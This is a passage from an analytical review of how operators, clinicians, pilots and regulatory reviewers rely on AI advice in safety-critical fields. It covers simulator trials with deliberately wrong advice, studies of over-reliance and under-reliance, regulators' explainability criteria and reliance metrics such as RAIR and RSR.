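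This trial suits AI better than the medical test in two ways. It measures the joint performance of crew and equipment directly, by what happens to the plant, and it routinely includes faulty displays. An applicant with an AI adviser could add a scenario in which the adviser diagnoses a stuck valve when a sensor has failed, then see whether the crew checks. The trial also costs much more than a test with 15 nurses in a mock ward, an expense that is easier to justify for a power plant than for a small software product.

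The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published its approach to AI in April 2024 and a joint paper with the Canadian and US regulators on developing AI for nuclear use that September. It also commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report whose recommendations are not ONR policy. Adelard considers AI hard to test because developers rarely specify exactly how it should behave and cannot easily see how it reaches its outputs. It therefore recommends analysing the whole system, including the people, before examining the AI component.

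Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge, and recommends using human-factors methods to help them develop appropriate trust. This would be difficult, because the operator has to notice that a plausible output is wrong, work out why, and keep the plant safe in the meantime. If a safety case depends on operators doing this, the applicant should show in a simulator that they can.

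Regulators' staff may face the same problem. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, considers reviewers who use AI to examine nuclear risk assessments, which estimate how likely accidents are. The AI might summarise a long submission, check it against the rules and flag anything unusual. A reviewer who has found it reliable may start to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong.

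Nuclear reviews can take months or years. Stein argues that this slow pace gives habits time to form and skills time to fade, and that each reviewer may assume a colleague has done the checking. He cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Still, it should help that reviewers have time to think, that several people examine the same material, and that they have to justify their conclusions in writing. Stein's remedies include independent verification, links from every AI finding to the underlying evidence, and regular exercises in which staff review a submission by hand.

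Stein acknowledges that direct operational evidence is limited because regilators have not yet used AI widely for this work. Most of his evidence comes from medicine, aviation and missile defence, where people usually decide much faster than nuclear reviewers do, so his warning about those reviewers is well supported but not directly established. A regulator could test it cheaply by giving reviewers an AI summary that omits a known flaw and counting how many find the flaw in the full submission.

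### A worked example: software that flags strokes

Suppose software examines brain scans for a blockage in a large artery, a cause of severe strokes. It moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list and sends an alert to the stroke doctor's phone. The radiologist still has to read every scan. The two groups have different tasks, so FDA's minimum would be 15 radiologists and 15 stroke doctors. If hospitals can adjust the alert threshold, the staff who set it may form a third group.

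The tasks and criteria below are examples, since FDA leaves manufacturers to define success. Only the first case has a time limit, because FDA accepts timing only for tasks where speed matters clinically.

| Case | Critical task | Criterion for success |
|---|---|---|
| The software correctly flags a blockage | The radiologist reads the scan urgently | Opens it within 5 minutes of the alert and reports the blockage |
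| The software misses a visible blockage | The radiologist finds it without help | Reports the blockage at the first reading |
| The software flags a normal scan | The radiologist rejects the flag | Reports that there is no blockage |
| The scan shows bleeding, which the software cannot detect | The radiologist looks beyond the software's task | Reports the bleeding and warns the stroke doctor |
| The patient moved, and the software could not analyse the scan | The radiologist recognises that there is no result | Does not treat the scan as negative |
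| An alert reaches the stroke doctor before the radiologist's report | The stroke doctor treats it as a suspicion | Examines the scan or calls the radiologist before starting treatment |

Testing only the first case would show that radiologists can use the software when it is right. The second and third cases test for over-reliance, the second through omission and the third through commission. The fourth is dangerous because a clot-dissolving drug can make bleeding in the brain much worse.

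In the second case, independent experts should first confirm that the blockage is visible. Radiologists also miss some blockages without the software, so the team needs to compare readings with and without it, which FDA's human-factors process does not require. Suppose each of the 15 radiologists reads two such scans with the software, and together they find the blockage in 21 of 30 readings. On equally difficult scans without the software, they find it in 27 of 30. The drop from 90% to 70% suggests over-reliance, although 30 readings are too few to measure it precisely.

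The team would then interview the radiologists who missed a blockage. If several of them took a low position on the list as a sign that the scan was normal, the order of the list is part of the cause, and a warning in the manual would probably do little. The company could instead move patients with severe symptoms up the list too, so that a low position no longer means only that the software found nothing. It would then repeat the second case with the new list. It should also repeat the first, in case flagged scans now wait longer.

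### Habits that a short test cannot show

Critics of this position object that participants in a test are alert, while over-reliance develops over months of uneventful use. This problem is hard to avoid when testing the stroke software. If one scan in 20 shows a blockage and the software misses one blockage in ten, it misses a blockage once in every 200 scans. At five minutes a scan, a radiologist would encounter one such error in nearly 17 hours of reading, on average. An afternoon's test therefore has to include errors far more often than they occur in practice, and participants may become suspicious after the second error.

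The FDA recognises part of this problem. It warns that people may be unusually careful in tests during development, as HAIKU's participants were, and that participants in clinical studies receive closer supervision and training than users in ordinary practice.

Supporters can reply that a failed test is still strong evidence. If alert radiologists miss a visible blockage that the software has not flagged, tired ones are unlikely to do better after a year of using it, unless experience has taught them where it tends to fail. A pass is weaker evidence. It shows that radiologists can find the blockage in good conditions, which a regulator needs to know, but it does not show that they will keep looking.

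The rest of the reply is to continue testing after approval. Mathias and colleagues recommend monitoring for over-reliance, and the last element of NUREG-0711 is a programme to monitor human performance once the plant is running. Monitoring is hard in radiology because a missed blockage doesn't appear in the records until somebody finds it. A hospital could have a second radiologist reread a sample of the scans that the software did not flag. But a regulator that relies on such checks approves the device before seeing their results, so it needs the power and willingness to restrict the device if those results are bad.

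When a manufacturer updates an existing product, it can test the habits users formed with the previous version before the new one is approved. It can recruit radiologists who have used the previous version for a year or more and have them read scans that the new version gets wrong. Newly trained participants would not have these habits. Such a test would suit an improved algorithm behind an unchanged screen, but FDA uses that same case as an example of a change that needs no new human-factors data in the submission.

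## Whether operators notice wrong AI advice

All four positions rely at some point on the operator to catch the system's errors. EASA expects the crew to confirm or reject the diversion adviser's choice, Kirwan wants the crew trained to verify it, and the pilots' associations want the crew to decide. Specialists in medicine and nuclear power would measure whether crews catch the adviser's errors, but they too would approve a fallible adviser if enough crews caught them. In a few recent experiments, researchers gave professionals poor advice and counted how many followed it. Most followed it in one experiment, but only about one in six did in another.

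### A diversion assistant that ignored traffic

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) report the experiment closest to the hypothetical adviser. They tested four versions of a diversion assistant with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers. The pilots' median experience was 2,500 flight hours, but the typical pilot had made only one or two real diversions.

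Each pilot flew alone in a desktop A320 simulator, with the assistant on a tablet beside it. The assistant showed a map and a table of nearby airports, including their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel left on arrival. Eight pilots used each version:

- The baseline version had only the map and table, without AI, and pilots could open it only in an emergency.
- The recommendations version ranked the airports once an emergency began and marked up to three of them as recommended. Pilots could see the criteria and edit them.
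- The continuous-support version never recommended an airport. During normal flight it highlighted possible problems nearby, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. It adjusted the highlights when the pilot entered the type of emergency.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The system ranked airports with a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not with a learned model. But the formula used so many criteria that, as with a neural network, pilots could hardly work out why one airport came first.

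The pilots faced three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the assistant's first choice, Paris Charles de Gaulle, was sound. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and the assistant recommended Casablanca. The third was meant to catch pilots who accepted the assistant's advice uncritically. About an hour before landing in Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The assistant's first choice was Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate, which has good ground connections for the passengers. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover had filled up.

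The assistant did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots beforehand that it considered only what the table showed. They had discussed the scenario with four other pilots, who brought up the traffic in Hanover without prompting. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if the pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room.

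| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 95% interval for that share | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 2–47% | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 41–93% | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 22–78% | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 14–69% | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations made this error six times as often as pilots with the plain table. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to a 39-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues ran a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and obtained a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large in about 2% of such experiments if recommendations made no difference. A two-sided test gives 0.04. But they compared three versions with the baseline, and a standard correction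 for multiple comparisons would raise either p-value above the usual limit of 0.05. The recommendations probably misled some pilots, but the study gives little idea of how many an airline should expect.

The baseline result is also less impressive given the last column of the table. Two of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover apparently did so because Berlin was closer, not because they had thought of the traffic, so their good decision was partly luck. By this count, five baseline pilots thought of the traffic, compared with two pilots who received recommendations, which is a smaller gap.

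The setting differed from an airline cockpit. There was no second pilot, who might have mentioned the traffic or might have read the same ranking and agreed with it. The pilots lacked some of their usual tools and had to think aloud, which the FDA does not allow in a validation test. Pilots who asked what the airline wanted heard that Hanover was one of its three preferred airports. That could have led some of them to choose Hanover regardless of what the assistant recommended, although it applied to all four versions.

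The result casts some doubt on the design that the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want, in which an AI system presents options, shows how it selected them and leaves the choice to the pilot. The recommendations version did roughly that, and six of eight pilots still took the first airport on the list. The two who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked through the problem themselves.

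### Support that comes before the recommendation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which pilots reason. In what they call backward reasoning, a pilot who sees a recommendation first tends to start from it and look for evidence against it. In the Hamburg case, a pilot could check everything in the table and find nothing wrong with Hanover, because the table did not include traffic. In forward reasoning, the pilot starts from the facts, thinks of options and compares them before deciding. Many airlines teach this order as FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check.

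"Forward" support helps with the early steps. On the flight from Tenerife, for example, the continuous-support version showed pilots during the cruise which airports were closest and whether those airports had any problems. A pilot could then choose Casablanca for anything urgent before the passenger fell ill, and compare any later recommendation with that plan. Six of the eight pilots with the combined version used the recommendation in this way. They also decided 82 seconds faster, on average, than pilots who had only recommendations, although the uncertainty range included no difference.

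Preparation helped less when Hamburg closed. The pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but now they had plenty of time and needed an airport near their destination. The highlights also introduced a bias. The assistant marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and even pilots who considered the runway harmless found the colour hard to ignore. That may be why half the pilots with continuous support flew to Hanover although nothing had recommended it.

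Forward support should be compared with recommendations alone, not with the baseline, to test whether it reduces over-reliance. Six of eight pilots made the error with recommendations alone, and three of eight made it with the combined version. If the two versions were equally misleading, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in six. Four of eight pilots made the error with continuous support alone, and the corresponding probability is about three in ten. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) nevertheless write in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that continuous support "led to less overreliance", a firmer claim than groups of eight can justify.

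They also describe an investment experiment in which each participant used two versions of a language model. One recommended investments, while the other asked participants to write their own plan and then commented on it. With the second version, participants ended up with slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but they were evenly split over which version they preferred. Forward support is plausible and has some evidence behind it outside aviation, but nobody has yet shown that it makes pilots better at catching a bad recommendation.

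### Doctors and imperfect treatment advice

An experiment with many more professionals complicates the case for less prescriptive advice. Doctors treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a model that compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations performed better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but had no advantage in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

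The researchers therefore tested the model on complex cases, where it would often be wrong without anyone planting an error. They gave 228 US critical-care physicians four to six written cases each. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's output. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice and withheld the advice on one case.

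| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation chose significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a list of options leaves more of the reasoning to the physician.

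Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without the recommendation, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. They also adjusted poor advice, often by accepting the proposed fluids and changing the vasopressors. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further from the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the case, while lists of options took their attention away from the patient. This explanation is tentative because only a few participants described such an effect.

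Differences in the tasks and the type of support help reconcile the two studies. A doctor can accept part of a recommendation, but a crew has to choose one airport, such as Hanover or Berlin. The written cases also gave the physicians the relevant facts, whereas the pilots had to think of something that their screen did not show. A list of options presented at the moment of decision also differs from forward support, which begins earlier. The sepsis results are still evidence against any general rule that several options are safer than one.

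In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and deliberately made two of the six dangerous, with doses far too high or too low. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

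The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. Counting doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure to 92%, but this is reasonable only in a hospital where a senior colleague is available. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the dose gave in and allowed it.

The doctors did much better than the pilots in the Hamburg scenario, but almost everything in the study's design made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that when other doctors tried out the cases, their judgements matched the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, there was no time pressure, and the final question drew attention to safety. The doctors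 in the study had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice. Even under these conditions, they let one extreme dose in six go ahead, which is not reassuring.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors show that after an unsafe recommendation, they looked more at the AI screen but no more at the patient's chart, the monitor or the mannequin. This suggests they caught errors by noticing that the dose was far from the one they had in mind, without investigating why. If so, they would probably have missed more errors had the wrong doses been closer to their own.

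*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a larger study, in which 450 nursing students and only 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Participants rated how concerned they were that each of ten patients would need emergency care. The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Every participant could see the vital signs and laboratory results that contradicted the misleading predictions.

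### Why operators miss rare failures

In all these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than an authority would accept in service. A good diversion adviser might be wrong once in several hundred flights, and psychologists have long known that people are bad at watching for rare events. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. The volunteers began to miss more double steps within the first half hour.

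In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout missed many more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability, apparently because steady performance gave them no reason to keep checking. According to Longterm Wiki, experiments that Mosier and Skitka reported in 1998 found that professional pilots also made errors of both omission and commission when previously reliable automation misled them.

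Fatigue and boredom partly explain why operators miss wrong advice, but rested operators also learn that checking rarely finds an error. Suppose the adviser is wrong once in 300 flights and a full check takes three minutes. Crews would spend 15 hours on checks for every error they found, often while other tasks were waiting. An individual pilot might go years without finding an error, and a pilot who skipped the check would almost never suffer for it.

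Less checking does not necessarily make the operation less safe. Suppose one adviser is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and operators catch 8 of the errors, leaving 2 bad decisions. A better adviser is wrong in 1 case out of 100, so it leads to half as many bad decisions even if operators never catch the error. But an applicant who measured the 80% catch rate on the first adviser and applied it to the second would predict 0.2 bad decisions per 100 cases, a fifth of the actual number. The operators' catch rate depends partly on how often the system fails, so an applicant cannot treat the two rates as independent when predicting bad decisions.

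A display can alert operators to events they have missed if the computer has detected those events. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes an experiment in a simulated command room, where 25 students, most of them in military training, used drones to help protect a convoy. An eye tracker followed where they looked on the main map display. If they had not noticed a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, after three seconds, the display showed a message or a flashing cue. Participants performed significantly better with these cues, and 88% did not notice the cues. However, the researchers did not plant any wrong advice, and the cues worked only for events the computer had detected. The diversion assistant could not have alerted anyone to the traffic in Hanover, because it had no traffic data.

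Experimenters also struggle to reproduce long periods without a failure. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, the automation malfunctioned in the last eight minutes of a 24-minute air traffic simulation. A controller in service might use a tool for months before its first serious error. The laboratory evidence is therefore probably more informative about how operators handle errors they half expect than errors they have stopped expecting.

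### Do laboratories exaggerate over-reliance?

Some researchers suspect that experiments may make operators look more gullible than they are. In a typical experiment, people with nothing at stake make dozens of unfamiliar decisions in a row, with little information about how to make them well, so accepting the computer's answer is a sensible way to finish. A pilot with passengers on board has much more reason to think about the advice.

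*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used lay people or online crowd workers. Research on air traffic control also often uses stand-ins for controllers. Researchers in Australia recruited 204 undergraduates for *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested the effect of long series of tasks. They gave 47 lay participants 50 short biographies and asked them to pick each person's occupation from five choices. A model suggested an answer, and exactly one suggestion in every block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Half the conditions also included explanations of the model's suggestions.

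If long sessions cause over-reliance, it should rise as the session goes on and stay lower in short sessions. Among participants who completed all the tasks in one session without explanations, the fitted trend in acceptance of wrong suggestions did rise, from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. Participants also spent less time on each task as they went on. But short sessions did not reduce over-reliance, and one analysis found more of it. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome as the long one.

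Zhang, Tong and colleagues call the question open, and their data support this. Zhang and Reicherts later wrote in a summary that over-reliance rose even when people had only short interactions spread over time. In the original results, however, it rose only among participants who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who did not.

The 2023 experiment tested only the length of the series, so it does not address the other objections. Real stakes are especially hard to create in a laboratory. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) varied the stakes of an X-ray task by changing how the disease and its treatment were described. In the low-stakes condition, participants received a bonus of £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. The stakes in such an experiment are far below those of a real diagnosis.

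The objection about unfamiliar tasks is weaker here, because the pilots were choosing airports and the doctors were treating sepsis, which both groups knew well. Some in each group still accepted bad advice. Neither group had a long series of decisions to get through, since the pilots made three and the intensive-care doctors made six.

The objection about missing information is partly logical. As *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues, a researcher cannot call participants' decisions biased if the experiment didn't give them enough information to identify a good decision. For example, they might not know how common each outcome was or how the researcher would score their answers. The Hamburg scenario mostly avoids this problem because the pilots knew the limits of the table and could ask about traffic.

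The problem can easily arise even with experts, as it did in the heart-attack scenario. The four pilots in the focus group had rejected Casablanca in favour of Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected most participants to disagree with the assistant. But 31 of 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with no AI. It was about ten minutes closer, which for most of them outweighed the advantages of landing in Europe. Without the no-AI group as a baseline, the researchers could have scored Casablanca as the wrong answer and recorded nearly universal over-reliance where there was probably none.

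Over-reliance can also look rarer in laboratory experiments than it is, because participants who know that a system is experimental are wary of it, as HAIKU's were. The intensive-care doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Low stakes and tedious tasks instead encourage participants to accept advice, and no one has measured which effect is larger. The evidence supports the claim that professionals sometimes follow advice they could have recognised as wrong, but it does not establish a general rate, and an applicant should not use a rate from an experiment on another system.

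### Rejecting correct advice

An operator who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the system. The doctors in Festor's study stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. At these rates, if a system gave an unsafe dose once in 100 times, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000 and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. A hospital would hardly tolerate that many interruptions, and the doctors would probably stop questioning the system long before the thousandth recommendation.

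Stopping a safe dose may do no harm, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis and the doctor's own choice may have been just as good. The harm from rejecting good advice is clearer when the system is better than the person. The nursing participants did at least 53% better with the most accurate predictions, and those who ignored such a prediction would have lost much of that benefit. An aircraft crew that rejects a sound recommendation may use up fuel while looking for an alternative.

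Some experiments suggest that under-reliance is more common than over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,592 members of the US public, and cadets at the West Point military academy, tried to identify aeroplanes with help from a decision aid. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

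Participants in that experiment gave their own answer before they saw the aid's, which probably made them more willing to defend it. The researchers also point out that they tested only errors of commission, so the task could not detect omissions, such as a pilot who stops looking out of the window. The result counters the idea that people believe whatever a computer tells them, but it does not show that over-reliance is rare in jobs that involve monitoring.

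The same group of operators can also make both errors, rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid that recommended steering left or right. They followed its advice in 75.3% of the trials where it was correct and 56.6% of the trials where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Making them more sceptical of all advice would lead them to follow less bad advice but also to reject more good advice. To reduce both errors, a designer has to help them tell good advice from bad.

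### Requirements the evidence supports

The best-supported requirement is to test operators with wrong advice whenever a system's safety depends on their catching it. FDA's validation tests and the NRC's simulator trials already provide a suitable format, and EASA could ask for the same under CS 25.1302. An applicant who planted only absurd recommendations could expect a result like Festor's, while one plausible recommendation that leaves out an important fact might mislead most crews. The trial should therefore include plausible errors of omission. It should also include a group that works without the advice, so that the authority can separate the system's effect from the difficulty of the task. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey's team likewise recommends testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

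Applicants should also report how often operators reject correct advice in the same trial. Otherwise, an applicant could pass by showing so many warnings that operators reject correct advice along with wrong advice.

The evidence also justifies limiting the credit an applicant can claim for human oversight. A catch rate from a trial in which every third recommendation is wrong does not apply to a system that fails once in 300 flights. For rare errors with severe consequences, the applicant needs a safeguard that does not depend on the crew suspecting an error, such as the separate landing-distance calculation in the diversion example.

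The case for requiring operators to form their own view first is weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong recommendations if they had to decide before seeing them, although they disliked the procedure. EASA could accept such a design, or continuous support, as one means of compliance without requiring it, since a crew short of fuel may not have time for an extra step.

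The evidence gives little support to two proposed requirements. The results for pilots and physicians do not show that offering several options prevents over-reliance, which ECA and IFALPA seem to assume in their rule. Telling operators about a system's limits is also not enough, though a provider might read the AI Act's wording on automation bias as requiring only that. All the pilots in the Hamburg scenario had been told that the assistant used only the information in its table, but six of the eight who used the recommendations version still chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

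## Whether trust scores and explanations predict correct reliance

Experiments give only weak support for using either trust questionnaires or system explanations as evidence that operators will rely on a system correctly. Applicants have good reason to look for such evidence because it is cheaper than running simulator trials with deliberately wrong advice. A questionnaire measures how much operators say they trust the system. The case for explanations assumes that an operator who sees the system's reasons will notice the bad ones.

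### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a common definition of trust as a person's expectation that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can see directly whether the operator acts on the advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which must perform well enough in the conditions at hand to deserve trust.

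Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each change without the others. A captain may follow the diversion adviser despite distrusting it because fuel is short, or trust it but reject one ranking after reading an ice report. The adviser may also deserve trust in July but not in January, even if crews feel the same about it and use it the same way.

EASA's concept paper separates trust from reliance less clearly. It calls its whole framework "AI trustworthiness", following a European Commission expert group that based the idea on lawfulness, ethical principles and technical robustness. Its glossary defines neither trust nor trustworthiness. It defines reliance as choosing "to depend on or to trust in" the system, and over-reliance as doing so excessively. By that definition, a pilot could over-rely on a system just by trusting it too much, without ever following bad advice.

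This matters for one of EASA's ethics objectives, ET-02, under which the applicant should ensure that the system bears "no risk" of creating over-reliance. Read literally, that excludes every useful advisory system, since any system that is usually right can create over-reliance. Under EASA's more workable anticipated means of compliance, reliance becomes over-reliance when the end user can no longer oversee the system, and the applicant's tests should verify that end users can. But end users who can oversee the system may still fail to do so, as the captain who accepted the icy runway did.

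### EASA's account of trust and explanation

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for giving end users understandable information on how the system reached its results. It separately covers the different kind of explanation that engineers need. Explanations become necessary at Level 1B, and EASA's example of a system at that level is an assistant that proposes the best diversion.

EASA treats explanation as only one influence on trust. Its other examples include:

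- the user's general experience, beliefs and earlier exposure to the system;
- the system's maturity, and the assurance processes behind it;
- a run of good outcomes;
- whether the output is the one the user expected;
- the quality of the interaction, which can be poor enough to make the user switch the system off.

EASA also points out that an explanation need not raise trust. One that warns of a malfunction should lower it. This is more careful than the FDA's draft guidance, which describes higher trust as a benefit of model cards.

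Several of these factors have little to do with whether the next output is right. A run of good outcomes also discourages checking. An output that matches the user's expectation may be wrong for the same reason the user is. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

EASA proposes five attributes that would make explainability measurable. The demonstrations in the last column are suggestions for the diversion adviser.

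| Attribute | What EASA asks for | Possible demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous explanation | Crews read explanations under realistic workload and state what they mean; the applicant counts misreadings |
| Relevance | An explanation that helps the user judge whether the output is appropriate | Crews judge sound and unsound rankings, with and without explanations; the applicant compares the errors |
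| Level of abstraction | Detail that suits the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | New and experienced pilots use short and long versions, in quiet cruise and with fuel running low |
| Timeliness | An explanation at the right moment, with more on request | The applicant compares the time crews need to read and act with the time they have |
| Validity | A valid explanation for each relevant output | The applicant changes the factor that the explanation names and checks that the ranking responds |

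Relevance is most closely connected to over-reliance. EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might cover the system's goal, the assumptions and context of its training, its usual reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. For the adviser, the useful information would be that its training data included few winter diversions. An explanation that mentions runway length, fuel and passenger connections could be accurate and still give the crew no reason to suspect ice.

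The advice on level of abstraction carries a risk. EASA observes that users who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may want more. A designer who set the level of detail this way would give the least information to the crew most likely to accept a bad ranking.

Time pressure limits what explanations can do in an emergency. EASA wants the system to inform the crew before any action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, but it sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical. The crew then depends on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability". So an applicant could not rely on the adviser's explanation as a safeguard in the most urgent diversions.

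Validity is the only one of the five for which EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance, and it may be the hardest to show. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which different explanation methods gave conflicting accounts of a model's output in the same case. Changing one input at a time, as suggested in the table, would expose an explanation that names the wrong factor, but it could miss one that leaves out an interaction between factors, such as a short runway that matters only when it is icy.

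### What questionnaires and eye tracking measure

Schemmer and colleagues used a typical trust questionnaire, in which participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Although the second statement mentions trustworthiness, answers to it still measure the participant's attitude.

Self-reported reliance scores predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on the AI also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The score accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores. A low score may therefore come from an operator who checks the evidence, and a certification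 applicant who tried to raise scores could discourage that checking.

Trust can also diverge from a system's actual performance. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review the output of a simulated object detector. Those who corrected the boxes around objects trusted the detector less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its classifications right or wrong. All groups thought the detector became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with software that sorted texts by topic, participants thought the software improved, although it had not.

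Eye tracking comes closer to measuring behaviour. It can show that a captain never looked at the ice report, which the final choice of airport does not reveal. But it cannot show whether someone understood what they looked at, or always why they looked. The intensive-care doctors in Festor's experiment looked more at the AI screen after unsafe recommendations, so a long look at the output may indicate either doubt or reliance.

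### Agreement rates and correct reliance

The simplest behavioural measures are the agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch rate, which is the share of decisions that people change after seeing it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found each measure in 8 of the 22 studies it reviewed. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore record three things in each case: the operator's first decision, the AI's advice and the operator's final decision. They set aside the cases in which the advice matches the first decision, because nobody can tell whether the operator then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Two ratios cover the rest:

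- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the operator was first wrong, the AI was right and the operator switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the operator was first wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the operator was first right, the AI was wrong and the operator kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the operator was first right and the AI was wrong.

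Both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

Suppose a radiologist reads each of 200 scans for a blocked artery, then sees the stroke software's result and makes a final decision. In 145 cases the first reading matches the software's result, and the radiologist leaves it unchanged. Both are right in 140 of these and wrong in 5. In 40 cases the radiologist is wrong at first and the software is right. The radiologist switches to the software's answer in 36 of these, so RAIR is 36/40 = 0.90. In the remaining 15 cases the radiologist is right at first and the software is wrong. The radiologist keeps the first reading in 6 of these, so RSR is 6/15 = 0.40.

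The final decision matches the software in 190 of the 200 cases (145 + 36 + 9), an agreement rate of 95%. Two other radiologists with the same first readings could reach the same rate in very different ways:

| Radiologist | RAIR | RSR | Agreement with the software | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described above | 36/40 = 0.90 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 95% | 91% |
| One who tells good advice from bad | 40/40 = 1.00 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 95% | 95% |
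| One who never resists wrong advice | 30/40 = 0.75 | 0/15 = 0.00 | 95% | 85% |

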